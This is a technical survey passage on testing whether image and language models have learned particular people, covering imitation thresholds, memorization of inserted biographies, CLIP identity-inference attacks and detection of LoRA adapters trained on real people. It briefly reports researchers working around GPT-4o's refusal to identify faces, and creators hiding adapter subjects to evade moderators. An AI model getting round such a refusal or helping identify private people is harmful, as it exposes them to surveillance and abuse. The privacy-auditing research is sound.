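A simple first test of whether a model has learned a particular writer is to ask how familiar it is with them. In the same study, the models rated their familiarity with each name or username from 0 to 3. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings separated the accounts it could identify from those it couldn't with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for how much the user had posted in the past year. But a low rating or a failed attempt to name the writer doesn't guarantee that the model has learned nothing about them. For 19 accounts that Fable 5.2 was only slightly familiar with, testing only at the lowest reasoning setting would have missed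 most of its ability, since accuracy rose from 8.4% at that setting to 44.2% at the highest.

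## How many examples a model needs

Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 identified prolific Reddit users far more often than occasional ones, which suggests that a model needs a certain amount of data about a person before it learns them. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, tried to find that amount for image models. They call it the *imitation threshold*: the smallest number of training images after which a model recognizably reproduces a person's face or an artist's style. For a person or artist *h*, it is

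$$T_h = \min\{\,k : R_h(M_k^h) = 1\,\}$$

Here *M<sub>k</sub><sup>h</sup>* is a model trained on exactly *k* images of *h*. *R<sub>h</sub>* is 1 if the pictures the model makes from prompts with *h*'s name are recognizable as *h*, and 0 if not. When *k* is zero, *M<sub>k</sub><sup>h</sup>* is the counterfactual model. The cost of retraining is again the obstacle. Verma and colleagues estimate that even with an efficient search, finding one person's threshold could cost about $10 million if there were 100,000 images of that person.

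### Comparing people instead of models

Their method, MIMETIC², takes one finished model and compares people who have different numbers of images in its training data, so it requires no new training. The team used four sets of 400 names: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. They tested three versions of Stable Diffusion and an older latent diffusion model (LDM), all trained on LAION, a public collection of web images with captions.

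The first step is to count the training images that show each person. Searching captions for a name isn't enough, because an image may not show the person its caption names. For example, some images captioned with the name of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, don't show her. On average, only 60% of images showed the person or style named in the caption. The team gathered up to ten reference pictures for each name and counted a training image only if its embedding was close enough to that of a reference picture. If a name appeared in more than 100,000 captions, they checked 100,000 of the images and scaled up the result.

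Next, the model makes 1,000 pictures for each name, 200 from each of five prompts such as "A painting in the style of X". The imitation score is the average similarity between these pictures and the ten training images most like them. The team measured similarity with a face-recognition embedding for faces and the CSD style embedding for art.

The last step is to sort the names from fewest to most images and look for a jump in the scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>400</sub>. The team used PELT, a standard algorithm for detecting changes in a sequence. In its usual form for changes in the average, it chooses the number of split points *m* and their positions *τ* to minimize

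$$\sum_{j=0}^{m}\;\sum_{i=\tau_j+1}^{\tau_{j+1}} (s_i-\bar{s}_j)^2 \;+\; \beta m$$

where *s̄<sub>j</sub>* is the average score in segment *j*, the first segment starts at the first name and the last ends at the 400th. The penalty *β* discourages unnecessary splits. The image count at the first split is the threshold. An algorithm of this kind fits flat steps to the data, so it will also report a split if the scores rise gradually, as long as they rise far enough.

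| Model | Training pairs | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | 400 million | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

Celebrities have the highest threshold in every row, and modern artists have the lowest. Verma and colleagues think politicians need fewer images than celebrities because they appear alone more often. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians had about twice as many single-person pictures as celebrities.

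The thresholds are less precise than they look. The team recalculated each one 1,000 times on random subsets of the names. Their results table gives the celebrity threshold for Stable Diffusion 1.1 as 399 ± 3, but the text gives 399 ± 85. The two agree if 85 is the spread of the 1,000 estimates and 3 is that spread divided by the square root of 1,000. The larger number is more useful because it shows how much the threshold depends on which celebrities are on the list.

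The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. The first version, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024), gave a range of 200 to 600 images for the three Stable Diffusion models, and the published version gives 200 to 700 for all four models. In places, the published text still uses a celebrity threshold of 364, which does not appear in its table.

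### Where the count goes wrong

To check the scores against human judgment, Verma and colleagues asked 15 people to rate how closely generated pictures of 40 celebrities resembled the real people. The ratings followed the automatic scores closely (rank correlation 0.85). Half of the celebrities were above the threshold and half below, and the threshold matched the human verdict in 82.5% of cases. For art, a single expert rated 20 styles and agreed with the threshold on 95% of them.

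Most of the celebrities who scored high with few images turned out to have other names as well. The actor Thandiwe Newton had only 172 images under that name, well below the threshold, but scored 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. She used to spell her name Thandie, and the team found another 12,177 images under that spelling. The model's text encoder treats the two spellings as nearly the same.

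The opposite error, a low score for someone with many images, is harder to explain. Cacee Cobb has 706 images, but she is alone in only six of them, and the model draws her poorly. When a picture shows several people, the model has little information about which face belongs to the name. But group photos explained only about 20% of these cases, and the team found no common cause for the rest.

The method treats any two people with the same number of images as interchangeable. Verma and colleagues tested this by comparing names whose image counts differed by less than ten, and the average difference in score was close to zero. However, they averaged signed differences, so a gap of +0.3 cancels one of −0.3. The average would be near zero even if scores varied widely among people with equal counts.

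The method also assumes that every image of a person teaches the model equally. To check this, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 (trained it further) on 400 images of each of five politicians who had become well known only after the model's release. They did this 20 times with different random selections of images. Each politician's score varied by only 0.02 or 0.03, but large random samples tend to resemble each other even if some photos are far more useful than others. The experiment also gives evidence against the assumption, because the politicians' average scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.38 even though the model was trained on the same number of images of each.

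The remaining assumption, as is usual with observational evidence, is that no other factor that affects imitation is correlated with the image count. This could fail if, for example, people with more images online also have sharper, more varied and better-captioned ones. The team tested the assumption by fine-tuning the same model on between 50 and 800 images of ten new politicians, mixed with 10,000 other images.

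| Images of each politician | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 400 | 600 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average imitation score | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

This is good evidence that adding images of a person makes a model imitate that person better, since the team controlled the number of images directly. It is weaker evidence for a threshold. Verma and colleagues put the threshold at 250 images because the score there reached 0.26, the average for politicians above the threshold in the original model. But the scores rise most between 50 and 100 images and keep climbing after 250, with no jump at 250 itself. The new politicians' images also made up a far larger share of the fine-tuning data than 250 images would among LAION's billions, so the close match with the estimate of 234 from the original model may be partly luck.

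A threshold for a whole domain therefore can't establish what a model has learned about one person. The definition at the start of this section gives each *h* its own threshold, but the method estimates a single value for a group, and Verma and colleagues say it can't give the threshold for Van Gogh. They still suggest that a model can't reproduce a face or style with fewer training images than the threshold, which could defeat a privacy or copyright claim. In the 2024 version, they said only that such claims were less likely to be true, and the evidence supports that weaker statement. Someone with 150 photos in the training data might be a case like Thandiwe Newton's, or might simply be easy for the model to learn.

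### Learning a style from twenty paintings

The thresholds apply to models that learn a person from scattered images during their main training. A model can learn from far fewer images when someone deliberately trains it on them. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues showed this in *Opt-In Art* (2024) with a model that had seen hardly any art.

The team took a large collection of captioned photographs and removed those whose captions mentioned art or whose content CLIP associated with art, which left about 9 million. One team member then checked 10,000 of the remaining images and found art in 71, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, but no paintings. The team trained the image-making parts of the model from scratch on this collection. For the text encoder, they used BERT, a language model trained only on text, because CLIP's encoder has learned from pictures of art.

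They then chose 17 artists with distinctive styles and 9 to 50 paintings by each, 22 on average. For each artist, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. Models of this type make pictures by removing noise step by step, so they train by predicting the noise *ε* that someone has added to a picture. The adapter's weights *θ′* minimize

$$\|\epsilon_{\theta\cup\theta'}(X_t, C^*, t)-\epsilon\|^2 \;+\; w\,\|\epsilon_{\theta\cup\theta'}(X_t, C, t)-\epsilon_{\theta}(X_t, C, t)\|^2$$

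*X<sub>t</sub>* is a painting with noise added at step *t*, *C* describes its subject, and *C*\* is the same description followed by "in the style of V\* art", where V\* is a made-up word. The first term teaches the adapter to associate the made-up word with the artist's style. The second keeps the model's behaviour unchanged when the word is absent, which helps separate style from subject. Because the word is made up, the adapter can't rely on anything the text encoder has already learned about the artist's name.

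With the adapter, the photo-trained model scored 0.34 for style similarity on the CSD measure, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.22 when prompted with the artists' names. In a study, 42 participants preferred the adapter's version of the style 76.2% of the time. However, Somepalli and colleagues suggest that a picture scoring below 0.5 lacks the artist's style, and 0.34 is still low by that standard.

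Ren and colleagues also checked whether the photo-trained model already contained these styles. They used textual inversion, which searches for a prompt that reproduces a set of example pictures without changing the model's weights. It recovered Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion but not from the photo-trained model, so the adapter had to learn the style from the paintings.

The team also trained the same kind of adapter on Stable Diffusion, whose training data probably included millions of artworks. People liked the results about as much as those from the photo-trained model, so photographs had evidently taught that model enough about shapes, colours and scenes for it to learn a style from about twenty paintings. StyleAligned, which copies the style of a reference picture without further training, depended much more on the model's earlier training on art. It scored 0.47 on Stable Diffusion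 but only 0.22 on the photo-trained model. Training on a lot of art therefore gives a model a general skill at picking up styles, but a model without that skill can still learn a style from training on the artist's work.

Twenty paintings can't be compared directly with the 200 to 400 images that artists needed in Verma and colleagues' table, because the two numbers measure different things. Each adapter trained for 1,000 steps on five pictures at a time, or 5,000 viewings in total. With 22 paintings, the model would see each one more than 200 times, with small changes in cropping.

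The team also trained an adapter on 11 works by the living painter Alan Kenny, with permission, and showed Kenny the results. Kenny found the compositions weak but thought that people who knew the work would recognize it: "They would spot it, and I spot it." Leaving an artist's work out of a company's training data therefore doesn't prevent imitation, because anyone with a dozen pictures and an open model can add the style later.

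### Inserting invented people into a language model

For text, the best controlled evidence comes from Hubble, a set of language models that Wei and colleagues trained to study memorization. The eight core models have either 1 billion or 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each combination comes in a standard version and a version with extra texts inserted into the training data. Before inserting the texts, the team removed web documents that closely matched them. It then randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. All the inserted copies together made up only 0.08% of the 100-billion-token collection.

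Some of these texts are biographies of invented people. Each gives a nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and identification number. One describes Dora Sloan, a competitive diver from Phoenix, Arizona. Because the number of times each biography appeared was random, the ones that never appeared are a fair control for the others.

A simple test of whether a biography was in the training data is to measure how improbable its text is under the model, using length-adjusted negative log-likelihood (NLL). The table gives this test's AUC for the models trained on 500 billion tokens.

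| Copies in the training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Memorization increases steadily with the number of times a biography appears in the training data, without an obvious threshold, and the larger model needs fewer copies. A biography that appeared once is almost undetectable, and one that appeared 64 times is easy to detect in the larger model.

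After 16 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller collection could almost always supply a missing detail if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name. Recall also varied by type of fact. The models reproduced email addresses well with every type of prompt, but couldn't produce an identification number from the name alone.

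A model may learn more about someone from reworded text than from exact copies. Wei and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on biographies reworded for each insertion. When prompted with only the name, it picked out the right details more often than the model trained on exact copies, at least for biographies with many insertions. Information about real people also usually comes in many wordings, so counting copies of one page could underestimate what a model has learned about them.

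The Hubble models also show generic skill. Even the standard versions, which were not trained on the biographies, could often guess a nationality from a name. The versions trained with insertions assigned higher probability to biographies outside their training data than the standard versions did, because they had learned the format from other biographies. A tester who compared only a standard model with one trained on insertions would mistake some of this generic skill for knowledge of individuals.

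### Why the same number of copies can have different effects

Each copy of a text usually has less effect in a larger training collection. When Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies on nearly every task. They call this dilution. Forgetting probably contributes to it, since copies in a larger collection are further apart. In separate runs, a model trained on the texts only during the first quarter of training had not retained them by the end, while one trained on them only during the last quarter retained more than usual.

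A threshold therefore means little without the size of the model, the size of its training collection and when the model saw the data. Dilution alone doesn't explain the image results, because LDM had the smallest training collection of the four image models but the highest thresholds. LDM also differed from the others in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate any one cause.

Controlled studies from 2026 give quite different counts. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) trained a small image model on a collection in which some pictures appeared up to 800 times, and compared it with a control model trained without the duplicates. A third of the first model's generated pictures were copies of duplicated images. By the paper's measure, memorization was already strong at eight copies, while the control model showed little memorization of the same images. But memorizing a single photograph may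 take far fewer exposures than learning to draw someone's face in new scenes.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into the training data of language models with 360 million parameters, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about those facts. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. These models probably needed more exposures than Hubble's because they were much smaller and because a question is less helpful than a prompt that repeats most of a memorized biography.

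*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with Hubble. It counted how often certain sentences from books appeared in OLMo 2's training data, and measured how much less probability the model assigned to each sentence when one word was changed. The difference was about the same whether a sentence had appeared once or 999 times. Dilution may be part of the reason, since OLMo 2 trained on about 4 trillion tokens, eight times as many as the largest Hubble models. A sentence also gives a test less evidence than a whole biography does.

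In the same study, the test's AUC again varied with the choice of control. For twelve famous sentences, the AUC was 0.83 when the controls were the same sentences with one word changed, and 0.94 when they were newly written modern sentences. With only twelve sentences, the difference could be due to chance, but the older literary English of the famous sentences may also have made them easier to tell apart from the modern ones.

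### Counting the right thing

What a model already knows can also affect how much it learns from a new example. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports on language models that were trained further on documents with new information. The models briefly picked up new facts about people, places and other subjects that had been common in their original training data, but learned little about rare ones. If this holds more widely, a new article about a celebrity teaches a model more than a similar article about a little-known person, and no single number of examples can be the threshold for both.

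The number of times a person's name appears in the training data is also a poor measure of what a model could have learned about them. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the names in 100 documents with invented ones and measured how much worse a model did on questions about them. The drop had no clear relation to how often the original names appeared in the training data (correlation −0.10). Name frequency was averaged over each document, which is a blunt measure, so exposure could still matter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) argues that recall depends on how many documents state the particular fact about the person, and that prominence is only a rough guide to that number. For example, if a politician appears in 10,000 articles and three of them mention a birthplace, the relevant count for a question about the birthplace is three.

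## Testing for a face

Counting a person's pictures, as Verma and colleagues did, requires access to the training data. Without it, a tester can show a model photographs of a face and see whether it picks the right name, or give it a name and examine the faces it draws. Faces are easier to test than styles, because a photograph of the person is a fairly definite standard. But an image model can draw a plausible portrait of someone it has not learned, from only the sex, age and nationality that the name suggests.

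### Matching photographs to a name

*Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Identity Inference Attack. It tests CLIP, the pair of networks that some of the style tests used as a judge. The tester must already have several photographs of a person, the person's real name and a long list of other names. The tester also needs query access to the model, but not its weights or training data.

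The team used up to 30 photographs of each person, 1,000 candidate names and 21 phrases such as "a photo of" followed by a name. CLIP compares each photograph with each completed phrase, and the closest match is its guess. For each phrase, the tester takes the name that CLIP guessed for the most photographs. The score is the number of phrases for which that name is the right one:

$$S = \sum_{n=1}^{21} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\, \underset{m}{\mathrm{mode}}\; \underset{z \in Z}{\arg\max}\; s\big(x_m,\, p_n(z)\big) = z_{\text{real}} \right]$$

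Here *x<sub>m</sub>* is a photograph, *p<sub>n</sub>(z)* is phrase *n* with the name *z* filled in, *Z* is the list of names, and *s* is CLIP's similarity score. Hintersdorf and colleagues concluded that a person was in the training data if *S* was at least 1.

They argue that false alarms should be extremely rare, because a random guess would be right for one photograph in 1,000 and would have to be right for many at once. They treat the photographs as independent, but all of them show the same person, so a name that suits the person's sex and apparent origin will tend to be the top choice for every photograph. The false-alarm rate therefore has to be measured on people who were absent from the training data.

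People absent from the training data were hard to find. The team tested CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, and the captions named all 507 actors the team first considered. They then searched the captions for 18 European actors and found eight who were never named. The test detected at least 69% of 144 people who appeared fewer than 300 times, and it wrongly flagged none of the eight. But a test that wrongly flags 31% of absent people would still flag none of eight about one time in twenty.

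A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The team trained 18 smaller CLIP models on 2.8 million images whose captions said "actor" or something similar in place of a name. They added named pictures of 100 actors and left out pictures of another 100. With 75 pictures of each included actor, the test correctly identified more than 95% of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the actors left out. With one picture of each, it identified about 25% of the included actors for one type of model.

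### Finding a name the tester doesn't know

*Multi-modal Identity Extraction* (Webster and Furon, 2025) lets an auditor count the people a model recognizes without having a name for every photograph. The tester has sets of photographs, each set showing one unnamed person, and a list of about a million names, mostly from Wikipedia articles about living people. CLIP guesses names as before. The tester accepts the most frequent guess only if it is far enough ahead of the runner-up, because wrong answers usually had close competitors with the same first name or surname.

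Webster and Furon tried this on a collection of photographs of roughly 8,000 people. For the most susceptible CLIP model, the method identified about 33% of them, with 99.5% of its answers correct. Generic skill can't explain that result, because even if a face suggests a sex and a nationality, those still leave thousands of possible names. For another large model trained on the same data, though, the method identified fewer than 1% at that level of precision. They saw no clear relationship between a model's size and how many people the method could identify.

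Webster and Furon also repeated the 2022 test with about 1,000 people in the absent group instead of eight. When they set the test to wrongly flag 1% of that group, it identified 45–55% of the people in the training data, depending on the model. At 0.25%, it identified 14–21%, compared with 25–36% when they used the million-name list and ten photographs of each person. They think the shorter list did worse because it lacked variety. If only one candidate name suits a person's apparent ethnicity, CLIP can pick it even if that person wasn't in its training data. However, 0.25% of 1,000 is only two or three people, so the figures at that setting are rough. They also counted people as present only if more than ten captions named them, so some apparent false alarms may be people who appeared in the training data a few times.

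In another version of the attack, the candidate names come from a chatbot that accepts images. The team showed GPT-4o, a model from 2024, one photograph of each of 4,000 people, after working around its refusal to identify people. It gave about ten names per person, which included the right name for 52.5% of the people, but many of the others were made up. Webster and Furon used CLIP to choose among the names, and it rejected the made-up ones best when they mixed in 10,000 unrelated names. After this filtering, the method named 22% of the people, and 95% of its answers were correct.

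The same method can check a developer's privacy claims. DataComp blurred the faces in its collection before training CLIP models on it, but Webster and Furon could still extract names from those models. The table shows the percentage of people they named while keeping 95% of their answers correct.

| Model | Ordinary photographs | Face only | Face heavily blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G-14, trained without blurring | 44.8 | 25.9 | 0.03 |
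| ViT-L-14, trained with blurring | 36.3 | 2.1 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B-16, trained with blurring | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0.51 |

Webster and Furon conclude that the blurring was probably too weak. The middle row also shows that a test with photographs can measure more than face recognition. The model in that row rarely named anyone from a tight crop of the face, so it seems to have relied partly on the hair or something else around the face.

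### Comparing four portraits

A model that matches a face to a name can't necessarily draw that face. To test an image generator, one could ask it for a portrait and compare the result with a photograph, but people worried about their privacy may not want to upload one. Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, developed a black-box test that needs only the name. It assumes that a model that has learned the face will draw the same face each time, while a model that hasn't will draw different people who suit the name.

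The team's data set has 1,269 people from English Wikipedia, each with a freely licensed photograph. The team measured fame by how many views a person's page received on 1 January 2026, and sampled people across the whole range, down to pages with ten views. They paired each real name with an altered one, replacing every part of the name with the most similarly spelled alternative that starts with the same letter. For example, Jodie Foster becomes Jolie Fuster, and Ali Zafar becomes Adi Zafer. None of the altered names belongs to anyone on the team's list of about 190,000 Wikipedia entries.

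The generator makes four pictures from the prompt "a picture of the person" followed by the name. A face-recognition network called ArcFace then turns each face into an embedding *e<sub>i</sub>* of length 1, so that the similarity of two faces is the product of their embeddings. The first measure, *dispersion*, is the average squared distance of the *k* embeddings from their mean *ē*:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \|e_i - \bar{e}\|^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|e_i\|^2 - \|\bar{e}\|^2 = 1 - \|\bar{e}\|^2$$

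The last step holds because every embedding has length 1. If the faces are alike, their embeddings point in nearly the same direction and the mean is almost as long as each of them, so dispersion is close to zero. If the faces differ, the embeddings partly cancel out and the mean is shorter. With an average similarity of *r* between different pictures, the squared length of the mean is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, and therefore

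$$\delta = \frac{k-1}{k}\,(1 - r)$$

Four pictures with an average similarity of 0.6 have a dispersion of 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. With an average similarity of 0.2, the dispersion is 0.60.

A model can also draw the same face every time because it has one stock face for names of a certain kind. The other measure, *centroid similarity*, is meant to catch this. The centroid *ê* is the mean embedding scaled back to length 1, which amounts to the average face for a name. Centroid similarity is its similarity to the closest average face among the other names in the data set:

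$$s_{\text{cen}} = \max\,\{\, \hat{e} \cdot u \;:\; u \in \hat{N} \,\}$$

where *N̂* is the set of those other centroids. A known person should have an average face that no other name produces, so both measures should be low for someone the model knows.

### How well the test predicts a likeness

Alper and colleagues used the photographs only to check the test. They defined *reference similarity* as the average similarity between the four generated faces and the real one, and fitted a formula that predicts it from dispersion and centroid similarity. *R²* is the share of variation in reference similarity that the formula explains for names the team left out of the fitting. They also used the same two measures to train a classifier to tell real names from altered ones.

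| Model | R², dispersion only | R², both measures | AUC, all names | AUC, more famous half | AUC, less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Even a perfect test would not reach an AUC of 1 here, because a model that has never learned an obscure person should respond to the real name and the altered one in the same way. The result for the more famous half therefore better shows how often the test works when the model has learned the person. On SDXL-Base, the classifier sorted about 90% of those names correctly. That is impressive for a test that uses four pictures and no photograph, but a test that gets about one name in ten wrong can't settle an individual complaint, and Alper and colleagues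 advise against relying on it alone.

The other three models are harder to test. SDXL-Turbo and Flux1-Schnell are *distilled*, meaning their developers trained them to imitate a slower model in fewer steps. Distilled models tend to produce less varied pictures, so four portraits of a stranger may look alike, which makes dispersion less informative. The Flux models also tend to lack variety, which Alper and colleagues link to tuning for attractive pictures. The Flux models are also worse at drawing celebrities. When the team asked for the actor Casey Wilson, reference similarity was above 0.37 for both SDXL models and below 0.07 for both Flux models.

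Wang and Song found that language models treated misspelled celebrity names as the real ones, and the altered names here are close enough to the real ones to raise the same problem. Alper and colleagues checked for this on SDXL-Base by comparing the altered names with 100 random combinations of first names and surnames. The altered names had slightly higher dispersion (0.58 compared with 0.55), so the model did not generally draw the celebrity for them. But because names like Jayes Nesbit gave more varied faces than ordinary random names, some of the gap between real and altered names may come from odd spelling.

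A tester needs no photograph of the person in question, but has to use photographs of other people to fit a separate formula for predicting reference similarity for each generator. The classifier needs only real and altered names. The wording of the prompt also matters. When the team shortened it to "the person" and a name, the AUC for SDXL-Turbo fell from 0.77 to 0.74, and the team had to exclude 13% of the names because the software could not find and align a face in every picture.

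### What a result near chance means

For the least famous tenth of the names, the AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56, depending on the model. Alper and colleagues take this as a sign that the test works, because the models haven't learned these people's faces and so respond to their names as they do to invented ones. But the models may be able to draw some of these people without the test detecting it.

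The photographs provide a partial check, because reference similarity measures likeness directly, while consistency is only indirect evidence of it. Reference similarity rose with fame for all four models, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53. The models therefore generally produced closer likenesses of famous people than of obscure ones, which favours the first explanation for the group as a whole.

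This doesn't rule out exceptions. Even a correlation of 0.53 means fame accounts for only about 28% of the variation in likeness. A group's AUC can also obscure a few people whom the model has learned well. Suppose a generator could draw a tenth of the group perfectly and had learned nothing about the rest. The expected AUC would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is within the reported range. The least famous tenth is about 127 people, so the generator could be able to draw a dozen of them perfectly.

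Comparing the pictures with reference photographs can't reveal everything the model has learned either, because it uses the same four pictures. If a model learned a face under another spelling of the name, as with Thandiwe Newton, or draws it only for a different prompt, both dispersion and reference similarity will miss it. This may matter most for Flux, which might draw a face from a description even if the name has little effect, as Su and colleagues suspected is true of artists' styles. A result near chance therefore shows that a model doesn't usually draw people in this group when given their names, but not that it has learned nothing about a particular person's face.

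Reference similarity also has a weakness in the other direction, because it gives some credit for generic skill. If a name suggests a young Korean woman, the generated face will probably resemble a real young Korean woman more than a random face would. The data set would allow a stricter measure, which follows the definition of person-specific knowledge more closely:

$$L_{\text{face}}(h) = s_{\text{gt}}(\text{pictures from the real name}) - s_{\text{gt}}(\text{pictures from the altered name})$$

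Here *s*<sub>gt</sub> is the average similarity to the real person's photograph in both cases. In an invented example, the pictures of "Jolie Fuster" have a similarity of 0.10 to Jodie Foster's photograph and the pictures of "Jodie Foster" have a similarity of 0.45, so the difference of 0.35 is the part that depends on the real name. An altered name can suggest a different nationality, so the tester would need to choose one that keeps the original's associations.

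### Errors in the face-recognition measure

All these scores rely on a network to determine whether two faces belong to the same person. To compare its results with human judgment, Alper and colleagues had crowd workers rate how closely SDXL-Base's pictures of 100 celebrities resembled their photographs, with nine ratings for each celebrity. Reference similarity correlated moderately with the ratings overall (0.56), but the correlation varied between groups. It was 0.74 for White celebrities, 0.72 for Hispanic or Latino, 0.44 for Black and 0.36 for Asian, and 0.65 for men and 0.47 for women. With 100 celebrities spread over four racial groups, the correlation for each racial group is based on roughly 25 people, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. The raters may also have judged some groups less accurately than others.

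The main experiment had similar gaps. On SDXL-Base, the formula explained 60% of the variation in reference similarity for White people and 39% for Black people. On Flux1-Dev, it explained 44% for men and 15% for women. But the AUC for telling real names from altered ones did not follow this pattern, and on SDXL-Base it was highest for Black people, at 0.96. Only 73 of the 1,269 people in the data set are Black, while 938 are White, so the figures for Black people are less precise. Alper and colleagues have no full explanation for the mismatch. They suggest that errors in the face embedding may make reference similarity less reliable for some groups, and that some altered names may suggest a different background from the original, which would make the pair easier to tell apart.

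Such errors could also produce false positives. If a network has trouble telling women of a certain background apart, it will give similar embeddings to four different women. The low dispersion may then lead a tester to conclude that the generator has learned someone who wasn't in its training data. A second face-recognition network would help catch this. When Alper and colleagues replaced ArcFace with an older network called FaceNet, *R²* fell from 0.58 to 0.49 on SDXL-Base and from 0.44 to 0.29 on SDXL-Turbo, but changed little on the Flux models. The AUCs stayed about the same.

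### Models that users train on one person

The people in these tests ended up in large models because their pictures were on the web. But anyone with a few photographs can train an adapter on one chosen person, much as Ren and colleagues did with painters. The most common kind is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small, shareable file that works only with its base model. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 221,304 items shared on the website Civitai, 15% of which were flagged as targeting real people.

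Some users train adapters to make sexual images of people without their consent. England and Wales outlawed generators intended for this in 2026, but *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) lists detecting a model that specializes in one identifiable victim as an open problem. Existing detectors look for categories of content, not individuals. The victims are often not famous. Mai and colleagues cite a study of the forum 4chan in which 55.8% of the targets of such images were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research.

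One advantage of testing a fine-tuned model is that the base model is usually available. It is the same model before training on the person's photographs, so it can serve as an approximate counterfactual model. The approximation is worse for celebrities, whose faces the base model may already have learned. The adapter also learns other things in the photographs, such as a background or a style of lighting.

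*What Lurks Within* (2025) uses this comparison in a test that doesn't require making any pictures. The tester names a suspected person or character and compares how the two models remove noise. On 690 models from Civitai, the test was right more than 92% of the time on average. That average covers cartoon, film and video game subjects as well as celebrities, so it doesn't show how well the test would work for someone who isn't famous.

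Holme, Storgaard and Bigdeli (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Face Images Against Fine-Tuned Latent Diffusion Models*, test whether someone fine-tuned a model on a particular set of face photographs. They train a separate attack model to detect this, and it worked significantly better when they trained it with generated images. They also found that watermarks on the photographs made detection easier. Watermarks could help a person prove that someone used their pictures, but a model can learn a watermark without learning the face. *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) broadens the test from particular photographs to any photographs of the person. Mai and colleagues report that membership tests work better on small, heavily trained adapters than on large models, but still don't consistently reach the very low false-alarm rates that legal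 enforcement would require.

Qiu and colleagues developed a method, SCOPE, for a moderator who has the adapter and its base model but doesn't know whom the adapter depicts. A LoRA adds a matrix Δ*W* to some of the base model's weights. For an input *z*, which here represents part of a text prompt, the size of the adapter's response is

$$\|\Delta W z\|^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\,(v_j \cdot z)^2$$

where the *v<sub>j</sub>* are the directions to which the adapter responds and the *σ<sub>j</sub>* are the strengths of those responses. SCOPE takes the two strongest directions in each part of the model that it inspects and searches for words that line up with them. It can do this without making a picture. It then generates pictures from the best prompts with and without the adapter, and picks a prompt whose pictures are consistent, resemble those from the other good prompts and differ from the base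 model's. For an adapter trained on Brad Pitt, the winning prompt was mostly nonsense but contained "bradldpitt" and "braddepitt".

The team scored each prompt by the distance, in CLIP embeddings, between its pictures and the adapter's intended output. For real people on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SCOPE's average distance was 0.078. The best rival that also lacked information about the subject scored 0.396, and a method that had example pictures of the subject scored 0.171. Some creators hide the subject by training the adapter to respond to a meaningless string instead of a name. This raised SCOPE's distance to 0.224, still under the team's cutoff of 0.3. The team also trained adapters to spread their response over more directions. Among those that could still draw their subject, only 4% escaped detection.

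These scores show that SCOPE can find what an adapter draws, but they don't show that the face belongs to a particular complainant. The comparison pictures came from the adapter itself, prompted with its real trigger, and CLIP responds to much besides facial identity. Someone would still have to compare the results with the complainant's photographs. SCOPE also requires the adapter's weights, and Qiu and colleagues tested it only on two older families of Stable Diffusion models. They warn that if SCOPE finds nothing, that is not evidence that the adapter is harmless.

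In cases involving sexual images, generating pictures to confirm a match may create new intimate images of the victim. Mai and colleagues suggest comparing a reference photograph directly with the adapter's weights instead, and they cite work in which researchers partly reconstructed training faces from a LoRA's weights. This test would still need a rule for when two faces count as the same person. Mai and colleagues found no guidance on how similar a generated image must be to a person for that person to be identifiable, or on whether automated tools need to agree with a human investigator.

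## Testing for facts attached to a name

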